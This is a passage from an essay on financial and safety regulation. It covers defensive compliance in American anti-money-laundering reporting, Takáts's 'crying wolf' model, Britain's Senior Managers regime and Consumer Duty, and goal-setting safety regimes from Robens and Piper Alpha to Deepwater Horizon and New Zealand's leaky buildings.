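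Ford says a good regulator would need enough staff, reliable information from firms, people who can check that information independently, and enough scepticism to disbelieve what firms report. One commentator on the FSA's plans said it would now be competing with the banks to hire "the same PhD rocket scientists". All this costs money, and Ford warns that principles may require more of a regulator than rules do, because supervisors have to discuss each firm's methods with it and decide whether they are good enough.

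### What the crisis discredited

The crisis badly damaged the name "principles-based regulation", but did much less damage to principles themselves. After 2009 the eleven Principles stayed at the front of the handbook, the character of the rulebook hardly changed, and the FSA went on punishing firms for breaching principles alone. The Financial Conduct Authority, which took over conduct regulation when Parliament replaced the FSA in 2013, kept the eleven Principles and later added a twelfth as part of its Consumer Duty. This response suggests that the wording of the rules did not cause the failures.

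The FSA lost trust in firms' managers, which Black thinks may have been a fatal blow to the substance of principles-based regulation. The FSA still inspected firms' internal systems, but it no longer accepted a good organisation chart as evidence that a bank was safe. It wanted to see whether the systems worked, and it reserved the right to disagree with managers.

Ford suggests that some requirements, such as those on capital, might work best as bright lines. One advantage is that they save the regulator effort. A limit on short-term borrowing would have constrained Northern Rock even while its supervisors were missing meetings or failing to record them, because a breach would have appeared in the bank's own figures.

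But someone would have had to write that limit before 2007, when few people in authority thought it necessary. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund reported a growing recognition that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing their credit risks to a wider range of investors. The Turner Review quotes this as an example of conventional wisdom that proved badly wrong. Officials who believed it would have been as unlikely to write a strict rule as they were to challenge a bank under a principle.

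## How do principles and rules alike drift into defensive compliance?

Defensive compliance can develop under either broad principles or detailed rules. A broad duty leaves firms unsure what to do, so they look for something definite to follow. A detailed rulebook gives them definite instructions, but each scandal exposes a gap and legislators add more detail. In both cases, people who fear blame add steps that will look good in hindsight, and nobody has much reason to remove them.

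### How a suggestion becomes a requirement

American banks must file a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when they have reason to suspect criminal activity. Banks wanted to know what to do when a customer kept behaving suspiciously after the first report. In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a "general rule of thumb", that they file a further report at least every 90 days, which was meant to reduce paperwork. In 2012 it added a deadline of 120 days after the previous report.

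The suggestion gradually became an expectation that banks would separately review every customer they had reported. John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible for financial crime, told compliance specialists in September 2025 that these reviews used up staff time without producing valuable reports. He described the guidance as relief that had become a burden (*Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, 2025). A month later, FinCEN (2025) and four other agencies published answers to common questions, explaining that such reviews had never been compulsory.

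Much the same happened with decisions not to report. In 2006 FinCEN encouraged banks to document these decisions but did not require it. By 2025 banks were complaining that officials expected more and more documentation. The new answers confirmed that banks need not write anything down, and that a short statement is usually enough if they do.

The process starts with interpretive risk, when a firm can't tell whether it has done enough. It asks the regulator, which offers a number or an example. Trade bodies put the answer into their codes, and advisers put it into the templates they sell. Examiners also find it convenient because they have to compare many firms. After that, only firms that depart from the template have to defend their approach, even if it's better. Staff record each step because the record may be their only evidence months later.

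In *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that people often find an open choice burdensome and turn it into a rule for themselves. He called this the "rulification" of standards. It can happen without anyone having a bad motive. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI may turn into a set of fixed rules in the same way.

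A settled practice saves work, but it does harm when it reflects caution or convenience and nobody has checked whether it works. FinCEN chose 90 days to save banks trouble, but banks then spent time on reviews investigators did not need.

### The risk of being blamed

The accounting scholar Michael Power explains why staff value the record so highly by separating primary risk from secondary risk in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004). For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Examining a doubtful contract more closely reduces both risks, but adding a disclaimer to the audit report reduces only the secondary risk.

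Power argued that organisations of all kinds had shifted their effort towards secondary risk since the mid-1990s. They built internal controls that assigned each risk to somebody and left records for outsiders to inspect. As these controls became more detailed, staff worried more about being seen to miss a step and paid less attention to the primary risk. He cited university references, which became so bland that employers hired consultants to check candidates. He also noted that the press expected British accountants and lawyers to send the authorities many "defensive" reports under new money-laundering rules.

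Power did not blame individuals, because a doctor or accountant who stops protecting themselves while everyone else continues takes on all the risk of blame and gets little in return. He therefore thought that changing liability law would reduce this self-protection only slightly. The modest savings from limiting doctors' liability fit this view, though the studies did not measure how much defensive medicine remained.

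Power's argument comes from a lecture, and he called his reading of the accountancy press "impressionistic". He did not measure how much work was defensive or what harm it did. The distinction is still useful for asking whose risk any given control reduces.

### How long rulebooks end up in the same place

Legislators can add a control after a scandal, even though they can rarely undo the damage. Power's example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed after Enron collapsed. It made directors assess their company's controls over financial reporting and made auditors give an opinion on them. American money-laundering law grew by similar additions. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 and five more such laws between 1986 and 2001. The 1992 law listed internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit as four parts of a compliance programme.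 In 2016 FinCEN issued rules on checking customers' backgrounds, which the industry sometimes calls the fifth pillar.

Each addition may be sensible, but the list seldom gets shorter. Few people complain about a useless item because it wastes only a little of each person's time, while an official who deletes it may be blamed if the next scandal involves something it covered. Firms' own procedures grow for the same reason. Power suspected that many firms exaggerate their legal risks and are more cautious than the law demands.

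Eventually, as in the American nursing homes, the list becomes too long to apply carefully. According to Hurley, the instructions for completing a suspicious-activity report now run to 170 pages, which wastes effort and leads to errors in the data.

### A rule and a principle in the same bank

Banks in the United States file two main kinds of report with FinCEN. A rule requires them to file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Criminals know the threshold and split their deposits to stay below it. In 1996 the authorities therefore introduced the suspicious-activity report, which depends on the bank's judgement. They left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn what would trigger a report and banks would have to keep studying how money laundering worked.

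Splitting deposits to avoid the cash report is a crime, and a bank that suspects it must file a suspicious-activity report. But Hurley complained that banks were flooding the system with these reports about businesses they knew to be legitimate, and that some of these customers lost their accounts. FinCEN had to explain that a transaction near $10,000 is not enough on its own to require a report. Some banks had apparently turned the principle of reporting suspicious activity into a crude version of the cash-reporting rule it was meant to supplement.

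FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the numbers of both reports.

| Fiscal year | Suspicious-activity reports | Currency transaction reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

Banks and other businesses filed about 13,000 suspicious-activity reports a day in 2025. The fixed rule for cash reports produces more than four times as many, and investigators do not use them all. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted roughly 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023. It thought FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports, for instance by changing the threshold, without making the system less useful.

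### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

Filing an unnecessary report carries little risk for a bank compared with missing a necessary one. In the mid-2000s regulators fined Riggs Bank $25 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million for failing to file reports, but they did not fine banks for reporting innocent customers. In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN imposed three penalties totaling more than $1.3 billion.

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts models how this imbalance affects banks' reports. A bank pays to monitor transfers and sees an imperfect warning sign of money laundering. It can't pass on everything it knows, so the government learns only whether the bank filed a report before deciding how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine only if the government successfully prosecutes a launderer whom the bank did not report.

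Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 10 are money laundering. Monitoring costs 1 per transfer. It raises a warning on 9 of the 10 laundered transfers and, wrongly, on 99 of the 990 honest ones. The bank then has 108 transfers with a warning and 892 without, including the one laundered transfer that monitoring missed. Each report costs the bank 10 to file, and the police have a one in ten chance of discovering an unreported launderer by other means.

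If the fine is 1,000, the bank does nothing, because monitoring all the transfers and reporting the 108 would cost 2,080 and save only 900 in expected fines. If the fine is 10,000, the expected saving rises to 9,000, so the bank monitors and reports the 108. It doesn't report the other 892, because the expected fine for omitting one is about 1.1, much less than the cost of a report. If the fine is 100,000, that expected fine rises to about 11.2, which is more than the cost of a report, so the bank reports everything.

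| Fine | Transfers reported | Launderers the police can expect to find by checking 50 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 108 | About 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

With the highest fine, the police learn no more from the reports than if the bank had filed none, because choosing 50 of them is the same as choosing 50 transfers at random. Society is worse off than with no fine, since the bank has paid for the monitoring and the paperwork. Takáts called this "crying wolf". Heavy penalties may deter criminals, but the bank is an informant, and it responds to the government's penalties by passing on information that is less useful.

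Takáts also concluded from the model that fines should fall as the harm from a crime rises. The police investigate more harmful crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report one is more likely to be caught. If the chance of discovery doubles to one in five, a fine of 50,000 that used to produce 108 reports will produce 1,000. Takáts therefore concluded that Congress may have made a mistake by increasing fines after the attacks of September 2001.

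His other remedy was a fee for each report. If the bank in the example also had to pay the government 10 per report, each one would cost it 20, and even a fine of 100,000 would no longer lead it to report transfers that had no warning, though it would still report the 108. With the fee, the bank has a reason to avoid useless reports as well as missed ones.

### How well the model fits

American data up to 2004 are consistent with the model. Fines rose steeply, and reports from banks grew faster after 2001 than before. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. But the data cover only one country over a few years, the estimates of laundering are rough, and prosecutors may have changed their priorities after 2001 for other reasons.

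The model is also less realistic in treating a report as a simple yes or no. Today's reports include a written account and go into a database that investigators can search years later, when a name comes up in another case. Criminal investigators at the US tax service searched it in 94 per cent of their cases in 2025, while 11.7 per cent of their new investigations began with a report from a bank or other business. Excessive reporting therefore probably makes the reports less useful as alerts, and does less harm to their use as an archive. In FinCEN's survey, 91 per cent of respondents who used the data found them valuable, though FinCEN warns that a low response rate may have affected the results. None of these figures measures how many of the 4.8 million reports anyone needed.

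Banks can't easily find out which reports are useful either. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reported GAO's finding that most law-enforcement agencies did not collect data on how they used the reports, so FinCEN could not give banks comprehensive feedback. Without that feedback, a bank has little to guide it except the fear of missing a useful report.

Switching from rules to judgement does not have the same effect everywhere. Italy had given banks standard criteria for reporting suspected money laundering, which produced many false alarms, and in 2009 it told them to judge the risk for themselves. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied the next few years and concluded that false alarms had probably increased. They also inferred from their model, rather than observed directly, that banks missed fewer launderers. They cite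 earlier work that found the same change reduced excessive reporting in the Netherlands.

Stricter oversight does not necessarily lead to worse reports. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential data from the Bank of Italy to compare banks before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after inspections, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to poor-quality reports. An inspector who examines a bank's methods may help improve them, whereas the threat of a fine only gives the bank a reason to file more reports.

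A large number of reports doesn't prove that banks are reporting defensively. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dirty Money* that American banks under pressure to make profits become lax about reporting, which attracts criminal customers and leads to more suspicious activity. If some banks are too lax, fear of penalties can't be the whole problem. Cutting penalties for all banks might help with the defensive ones but make the lax ones worse.

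### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

The October 2025 answers ended some practices that banks had mistaken for legal requirements, but they did not change the requirements themselves. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger reform. Banks would have to direct more attention to high-risk customers than to low-risk ones, and supervisors would act mainly against significant or systemic failures in a bank's programme rather than focus on "mere technical compliance". Banking supervisors would also have to let FinCEN review any significant action before they took it. FinCEN had not finalised the proposal in September 2026, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advised banks on how to prepare.

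In 2024, FinCEN had proposed a different reform, which would have based each bank's programme on a documented risk assessment. Commenters objected that banks already assessed their risks and that the requirement would add a "check-the-box" exercise. FinCEN withdrew the proposal. But many of those commenters also asked what an "effective, risk-based, and reasonably designed" programme meant, and some wanted definitions in the regulation. The 90-day review began the same way, with a reasonable request for clarity.

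Hurley wants examiners to measure a bank's output instead of its procedures. They would look first at how well it reports what investigators need and then at how rarely it misses something it should have caught. In Takáts's terms, the first measure would give banks the reason they lack to avoid useless reports. The second, if examiners gave it too much weight, would bring back the incentive to report everything. Hurley added that examiners too have an incentive to protect themselves with paperwork, and he asked how to stop bank executives from keeping the savings from lighter compliance for themselves.

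### Britain makes named managers responsible

The financial crisis ruined the FSA's reputation, but British regulators kept using broad duties and made named individuals responsible for some of them. In 2013, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or by pointing out that everyone had agreed to a decision. Executives could therefore avoid blame by avoiding knowledge, and they were often safest leaving no record.

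Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in banks in March 2016 and covered nearly all regulated financial firms by the end of 2019. It has three parts. Regulators must approve people for the most senior jobs, and each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. Firms must certify every year that other staff who could do serious harm are fit for their work. Most employees must follow basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity.

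The regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a requirement in the manager's area and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. Legislators first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the plan before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that the manager did not. "Reasonable steps" is a principle, so managers face the usual risk that the regulator will interpret it differently than they did. Law firms and consultants advise managers to keep evidence of what they did, and statements of responsibilities, handover notes and committee minutes all become potential evidence.

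The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator. However, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found in a 2019 review of banks that many firms had trained their staff in the conduct rules but could not explain what a breach would look like in their own business.

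Respondents to a government review in 2023 mostly supported the regime's aims but complained about slow approvals and administrative work. In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed reforms meant to halve the burden. The Treasury proposed taking the certification scheme out of legislation, so that the regulators could design a more flexible one, and reducing the number of jobs that need advance approval. The regulators proposed giving firms more time to fill a vacant post and requiring fewer updates to the statements of responsibilities. They planned to settle these changes in 2026. The proposals would leave the duty to take reasonable steps in place.

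### The Consumer Duty

The FCA took the other large step back towards broad duties in July 2023, when its Consumer Duty came into force for products on sale. Its central principle requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Three general rules expand on this by requiring firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover products, price, communications and customer support. A firm must monitor the results its customers get, and its board must review a report on them at least once a year.

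This is a better basis for useful records than the old Treating Customers Fairly programme, because it focuses on what happened to customers. The number of people who cancelled a policy once they understood it gives a firm information that staff training records don't. But the FCA published well over a hundred pages of guidance with its rules, and firms also had to show the FCA that they were complying. Before the Duty began, the FCA estimated that firms would spend between about £700 million and £2.4 billion preparing for it. Firms later complained of duplicated requirements and long assessments of products whose value nobody doubted.

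When the FCA reviewed the first annual board reports in 2024, it praised firms that used good data to identify poor outcomes and criticised those that asserted good outcomes without enough evidence. The second kind of report resembles the trustee's lawyerly caution or the broker's signed forms, because it records little more than the firm's confidence. But publishing examples of good reports may also give firms a new template to copy.

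The FCA has since removed some requirements. In February 2025 it stopped expecting each board to appoint a "champion" for the Duty. Later that year it stopped requiring insurers to review every product at least every 12 months and let them set the interval according to the risk of harm. It also promised to clarify how far the Duty applies to wholesale firms, which deal mainly with other businesses, and planned further consultation in 2026. Wholesale firms had been applying the Duty widely in case the FCA expected it, the cautious reading that Schwarcz predicted.

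### Does personal liability sharpen judgement?

Supporters of personal liability argue that a manager with a named responsibility has a reason to find out whether something works. The collapse of TSB Bank's computer services in April 2018 supports their argument. The bank moved its customers to a new system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the system. The supplier had given TSB a written assurance, but it did not establish that the system would work.

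A penalty like this weakens the incentive to collect documents for their own sake. Other managers can learn that a supplier's letter will not protect them unless they have tested its claims. But they could also respond by getting a longer letter, a second opinion from consultants and minutes showing that the board discussed both.

Critics point to the same imbalance as in Takáts's model. A manager may lose their career for failing to act, but the regulator will hardly ever penalise one for commissioning an unnecessary review, because the firm and its customers bear the cost. Defensive medicine arises from a similar imbalance. However, doctors usually carry insurance and face private lawsuits, while a British senior manager answers to a regulator that can consider the manager's conduct as a whole.

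The British evidence supports a limited claim for personal liability. Clear responsibilities make it harder for executives to shift blame to a committee, and firms report better behaviour. Nobody has shown that managers now make better decisions, or measured how much of their extra documentation is defensive. Liability seems most likely to improve judgement when managers can test whether a risk has fallen, as they can with a computer system before its launch. When it may take years to tell a good decision from a bad one, managers can only show that they made an effort, and the safest way to do that is to document it.

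### Telling useful records from defensive ones

The length of a record is a poor guide to whether it is defensive. Suppose a bank officer decides not to report a restaurant that deposits about $9,000 in cash every Monday. The officer could write, "Activity reviewed in line with policy; no suspicion identified." Or the officer could write that the deposits match the restaurant's weekend takings, and that they will look again if the deposits continue while the restaurant is closed in August. Both notes are short and could protect the officer, but only the second would help a colleague who took over the account, because it gives a reason that later events could prove wrong.

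A useful record also has a reader who might act on it. A regulator could sample files and ask who opened each one after its author finished it, and what that person then did differently. If a thousand completed forms all reach the same conclusion, either every case was easy or the form does not affect the decision. The date also matters, because a note can influence a decision only if it was written beforehand. A note written after a complaint mainly helps the defence.

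Some records can be tested directly. Investigators could grade a random sample of suspicious-activity reports without knowing which bank sent them. A regulator could let some banks stop a disputed review and check whether they missed more crime than the banks that continued it. Such trials would be harder for rare disasters, because a few years without one would prove little.

The hardest problem is that the most useful records are often the most dangerous to the people who write them. An engineer who writes down a serious doubt gives colleagues a chance to fix the fault, but also gives a prosecutor evidence that the firm knew about it. Power called for "safe havens" in which professionals could make honest judgements that might later prove mistaken, while rogues would still face punishment. A regulator could move towards this by counting a prompt, candid record in the firm's favour even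 when the decision turned out badly. It would have to keep doing so after a disaster, when the public and politicians would want someone to blame.

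## How do goal-setting safety regimes work, and where have they failed?

Goal-setting regimes rely on the operator's own argument that its work is safe enough. Writing that argument is supposed to make engineers look for hazards, but it can also become paperwork that protects its authors. Britain has applied broad safety goals to most workplaces since 1974, and later added stricter regimes for its most dangerous industries.

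### Robens and the duty to do what is reasonably practicable

By 1970 British safety law had grown for more than a century, usually by adding rules for particular machines and trades. The government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review it, and the committee reported in 1972. According to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, the committee counted nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and Robens saw "too much law of the wrong type". A new regulation took five years on average from first draft to enactment, and one took fifteen. Robens also thought that so much detail encouraged managers and workers to see safety as the inspectors' responsibility rather than their own.

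Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It requires every employer to ensure the health and safety of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and to protect other people whom the work might endanger. A prosecuted employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Act in most dangerous industries. Some fixed limits still apply under the Act, such as the maximum concentration of asbestos fibres in the air workers breathe.

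The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the Act. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner's widow sued after part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed him. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains, mine owners had an absolute duty to make such roads secure, and could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. The board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway. The Court of Appeal answered that it had to shore up only those that needed support.

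The court told owners to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner could refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This test favours safety, because a precaution can be compulsory even when the sacrifice outweighs the risk. An operator has to reduce a risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is not.

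Inspectors seldom do this weighing from scratch. They usually compare the firm's precautions with "relevant good practice", meaning the controls that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussions with industry, unions and others. A firm may use another method if it can show that the method works at least as well, but it may not use a cost calculation to justify falling below established good practice. For ordinary hazards, good practice therefore works much like a set of rules. Judging what is reasonable matters most for new or complicated hazards, which have no established good practice yet.

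### A worked example

Suppose a plant has 25 years left to run. Its operator could spend £2 million to remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 50 people. This would prevent an expected 0.005 deaths a year, or 0.125 over the 25 years.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 for the human loss and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output. The measure is therefore worth £11,320 a year, or £283,000 over 25 years. Discounting later benefits at the effective rate of 1.5 per cent that HSE recommends for safety benefits reduces the total to about £235,000, so the measure costs about 8.5 times as much as it is worth.

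An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a safety measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. Under *Edwards*, whether the measure is required depends on how many times greater than the benefits the cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for this, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. HSE's nuclear inspectors took their starting point from evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

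| Disproportion factor | The most an operator would have to spend | Is the £2 million measure compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £469,000 | No |
| 3 | £704,000 | No |
| 10 | £2,345,000 | Yes |

Whether the operator must adopt the measure may depend on whether the 50 people are neighbours or employees. If the accident would always kill the same 50, each of them faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every year. According to UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British pipeline operators, this is the most that HSE tolerates for a member of the public, but only a tenth of the limit for a worker. For neighbours, the risk is therefore high and a factor of 10 makes the measure compulsory, while for employees a factor of 3 lets the operator refuse it. An inspector could still argue for more than 3, because HSE is also concerned about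 accidents that kill many people at once. UKOPA avoids this argument by recommending a factor of 10 to any pipeline company that has not set its own.

The result also depends heavily on the risk estimate. If the yearly chance is 1 in 12,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the benefit falls to about £195,000 and the operator may refuse the measure even at a factor of 10. No plant has run long enough to show which figure is right. An operator who wants to avoid the expense may therefore be tempted to use the lower estimate, and the inspector needs enough expertise to challenge it. HSE expects operators to test how much the result changes when the assumptions change, especially if they are using the calculation to justify doing nothing.

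The example leaves out savings to the operator, such as avoiding the loss of its plant in an explosion, which HSE would subtract from the £2 million. The calculation does not depend on whether the operator can afford the measure. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds rich and poor operators to the same standard.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform run by Occidental Petroleum, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That evening the other pump failed. The night shift did not know the valve was missing, because the system of written permits had not passed the information on, and they started the first pump. Gas escaped and exploded. The platform's firewalls could resist an oil fire but not a blast, and the explosion put the control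 room out of action. Pipelines from other platforms then burst and fed the fire. Many of the crew waited for orders in the accommodation block while it filled with smoke, and 167 people died in the disaster.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that government inspectors had visited the platform but examined it too superficially to test how Occidental managed safety. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production. The regulations specified in detail what equipment operators had to carry, but did not require them to work out how a fire on their own platform might start, spread and trap people. A 1986 report to Occidental had warned that a large gas fire could quickly destroy the structure, but managers had considered such a fire too unlikely to plan for.

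The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations and moved offshore safety to HSE. Under regulations made in 1992, nobody may operate a platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case, the same kind of document that some researchers now propose for frontier AI. The operator has to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as a blowout or a collision with a ship, and estimate the likelihood and consequences of each. The operator then describes the controls, argues that they reduce the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and shows that its management system will keep them working. Cullen thought the safety case was mainly a way for the company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily a way to convince the regulator.

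HSE's specialists assess whether the safety case is sound. They can ask for more evidence or reject the case, and inspectors later visit the platform to check that it matches what the operator described. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered similar reports from chemical plants and reduced the operator's task to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Acceptance means that HSE finds the operator's argument adequate, but the operator remains responsible for the platform.

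Cullen wanted to keep some fixed requirements, and several remain. An operator must review the safety case at least every five years and have an independent, competent person verify the equipment on which safety depends. Ships must stay 500 metres away. A hazardous pipeline connected to a platform must have an emergency shut-down valve, a requirement introduced in direct response to the burst pipelines at Piper Alpha. These rules cover points where the right answer is known and varies little between platforms.

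### American offshore drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

American regulators stayed closer to the older model. The Minerals Management Service, which also collected the government's oil royalties, issued detailed regulations and incorporated many industry standards into them. Its inspectors worked from a checklist of possible violations. In the early 1990s the agency considered requiring companies to adopt safety management systems, but left them voluntary.

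On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. Shortly before, the crew had misread the result of a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure in a well to see whether the cement seal holds. The regulations were detailed, but they did not require this test or explain how to perform it. A checklist could also establish that BP had a spill plan, but not that anyone had thought about it. The agency had approved a plan that listed walruses among the animals at risk in the Gulf, although none live there.

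The government broke up the agency and added requirements of both kinds.

| | Britain since Cullen | United States before 2010 | United States after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | A safety case for each installation | Detailed rules for equipment and procedures | More detailed rules, plus a compulsory safety management system |
| Before work starts | Regulator accepts the safety case | Regulator approves plans and drilling permits | Regulator approves plans and drilling permits |
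| Checks by outsiders | Independent verification of critical equipment | Mainly government inspection | Outside audits of the management system and certification of some equipment |

New rules in 2010 made negative pressure tests compulsory, and a 2016 rule set detailed requirements for blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster had recommended something closer to the British safety case. The United States chose management-based regulation instead, so a company does not have to persuade a regulator that the whole installation is safe enough.

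Goal-setting regimes had similar incidents at about the same time. In August 2009 the Montara well off Australia blew out and leaked for more than ten weeks. The regime there let the operator propose its own methods, and the official inquiry found that the local regulator had approved the operator's plans without enough scrutiny. In May 2010 Statoil nearly lost control of a well on the Gullfaks C platform in Norway, another pioneer of goal-setting.

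### American nuclear power becomes risk-informed

US nuclear regulators moved away from prescription without giving it up, as their fire rules show. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation, and the fire disabled many safety systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 1980 with exact requirements for older plants. An operator could, for example, separate the cables of a safety system from those of its backup with a barrier that would withstand fire for three hours, or keep them more than 20 feet apart and install detectors and automatic sprinklers.

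Twenty feet is easy to measure, but it may be too little beside a large tank of oil and more than enough in an empty concrete corridor. Since 2004 the NRC has let operators instead model the fires that could occur in each area, estimate how much each fire adds to the chance of damage to the reactor core, and concentrate protection where the risk is greatest.

The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed", not "risk-based", because a low risk estimate is not enough on its own to justify a change. Under guidance from 1998, an operator that wants to change a plant's approved design or operation has to estimate how the change would affect the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC treats an increase of less than one in a million as very small. The operator must also show that the plant would keep several independent layers of protection and a margin for error, in case the estimate is wrong.

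The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio showed why that caution matters. In 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel and drafted an order to shut the plant down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and after considering an estimate of the risk, the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Inspectors then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the vessel's steel head, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The risk estimate had covered cracks but not a hole like this, and the audit office of the US Congress later criticised it as poorly done.

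### What the outcome figures can prove

Deaths at work in Britain have fallen steeply since Robens, but not only because of the 1974 Act. Peninsula's *HSE's annual statistics reveal rise in UK's work-related ill-health and injuries* quotes HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, who put the fall in fatal injuries to employees at around 85 per cent over the 50 years after the Act. Over the same period, Britain closed nearly all its coal mines and much of its heavy industry, millions of people took safer jobs in offices and shops, and machines and medical care improved. No similar country kept the old British law, so there is no comparison that would separate the Act's effect from the effects of these other changes.

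The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. This is some evidence for the European approach, because the comparison partly holds company culture constant. But the two industries also differed in their wells, contractors, weather and labour relations, and Europe's regulators were better staffed. Most of the deaths came from individual accidents such as falls, which a company can prevent while still mismanaging the risk of an explosion.

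No platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has occurred in British waters since 1988, but luck could explain this. If the old regime would have produced one such disaster every 25 years on average, the chance of going 38 years without one would be roughly one in five. Regulators therefore also count smaller warnings such as gas leaks, which are frequent enough to reveal a trend. However, a company may respond by reporting fewer of them.

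American nuclear plants have also run more reliably and reported fewer serious events since the 1980s, though much of the improvement came before the main risk-informed reforms. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect and compare plants, and many plants later passed to companies that specialised in running them. The figures still suggest that regulators can relax some prescriptive rules without an obvious loss of safety, at least where the industry has decades of operating data.

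### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with performance requirements in the early 1990s. Roofs and outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. A builder could follow an officially accepted design or propose another, and either the local council or a private certifier decided whether it complied.

Builders took up a fashionable Mediterranean style with flat roofs, small eaves and smooth plaster-like cladding, often fixed directly to a timber frame. Water entered through cracks and around windows and, with no cavity behind the cladding, could not drain away. A change to the timber standard in the 1990s had also let builders use framing without preservative, so the wet frames rotted. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

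In a 2003 paper, the American political scientist Peter May blamed the affair on a lack of accountability more than on the idea of performance requirements. The new law gave builders freedom over their methods but did not reliably hold anyone accountable for the results. Private certifiers depended on builders for business. The national building authority had few staff and was slow to act on warnings. The damage could take years to appear, and by then many of the companies responsible had closed, which left owners to sue their councils.

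The government went back to treated timber for most house frames. A new Building Act in 2004 introduced licences for builders and closer supervision of the bodies that approve their work, but kept the performance-based code.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft derived from a 1950s airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when leaking fuel touched a very hot air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The duct and the fuel pipes had been dangerously close together for decades.

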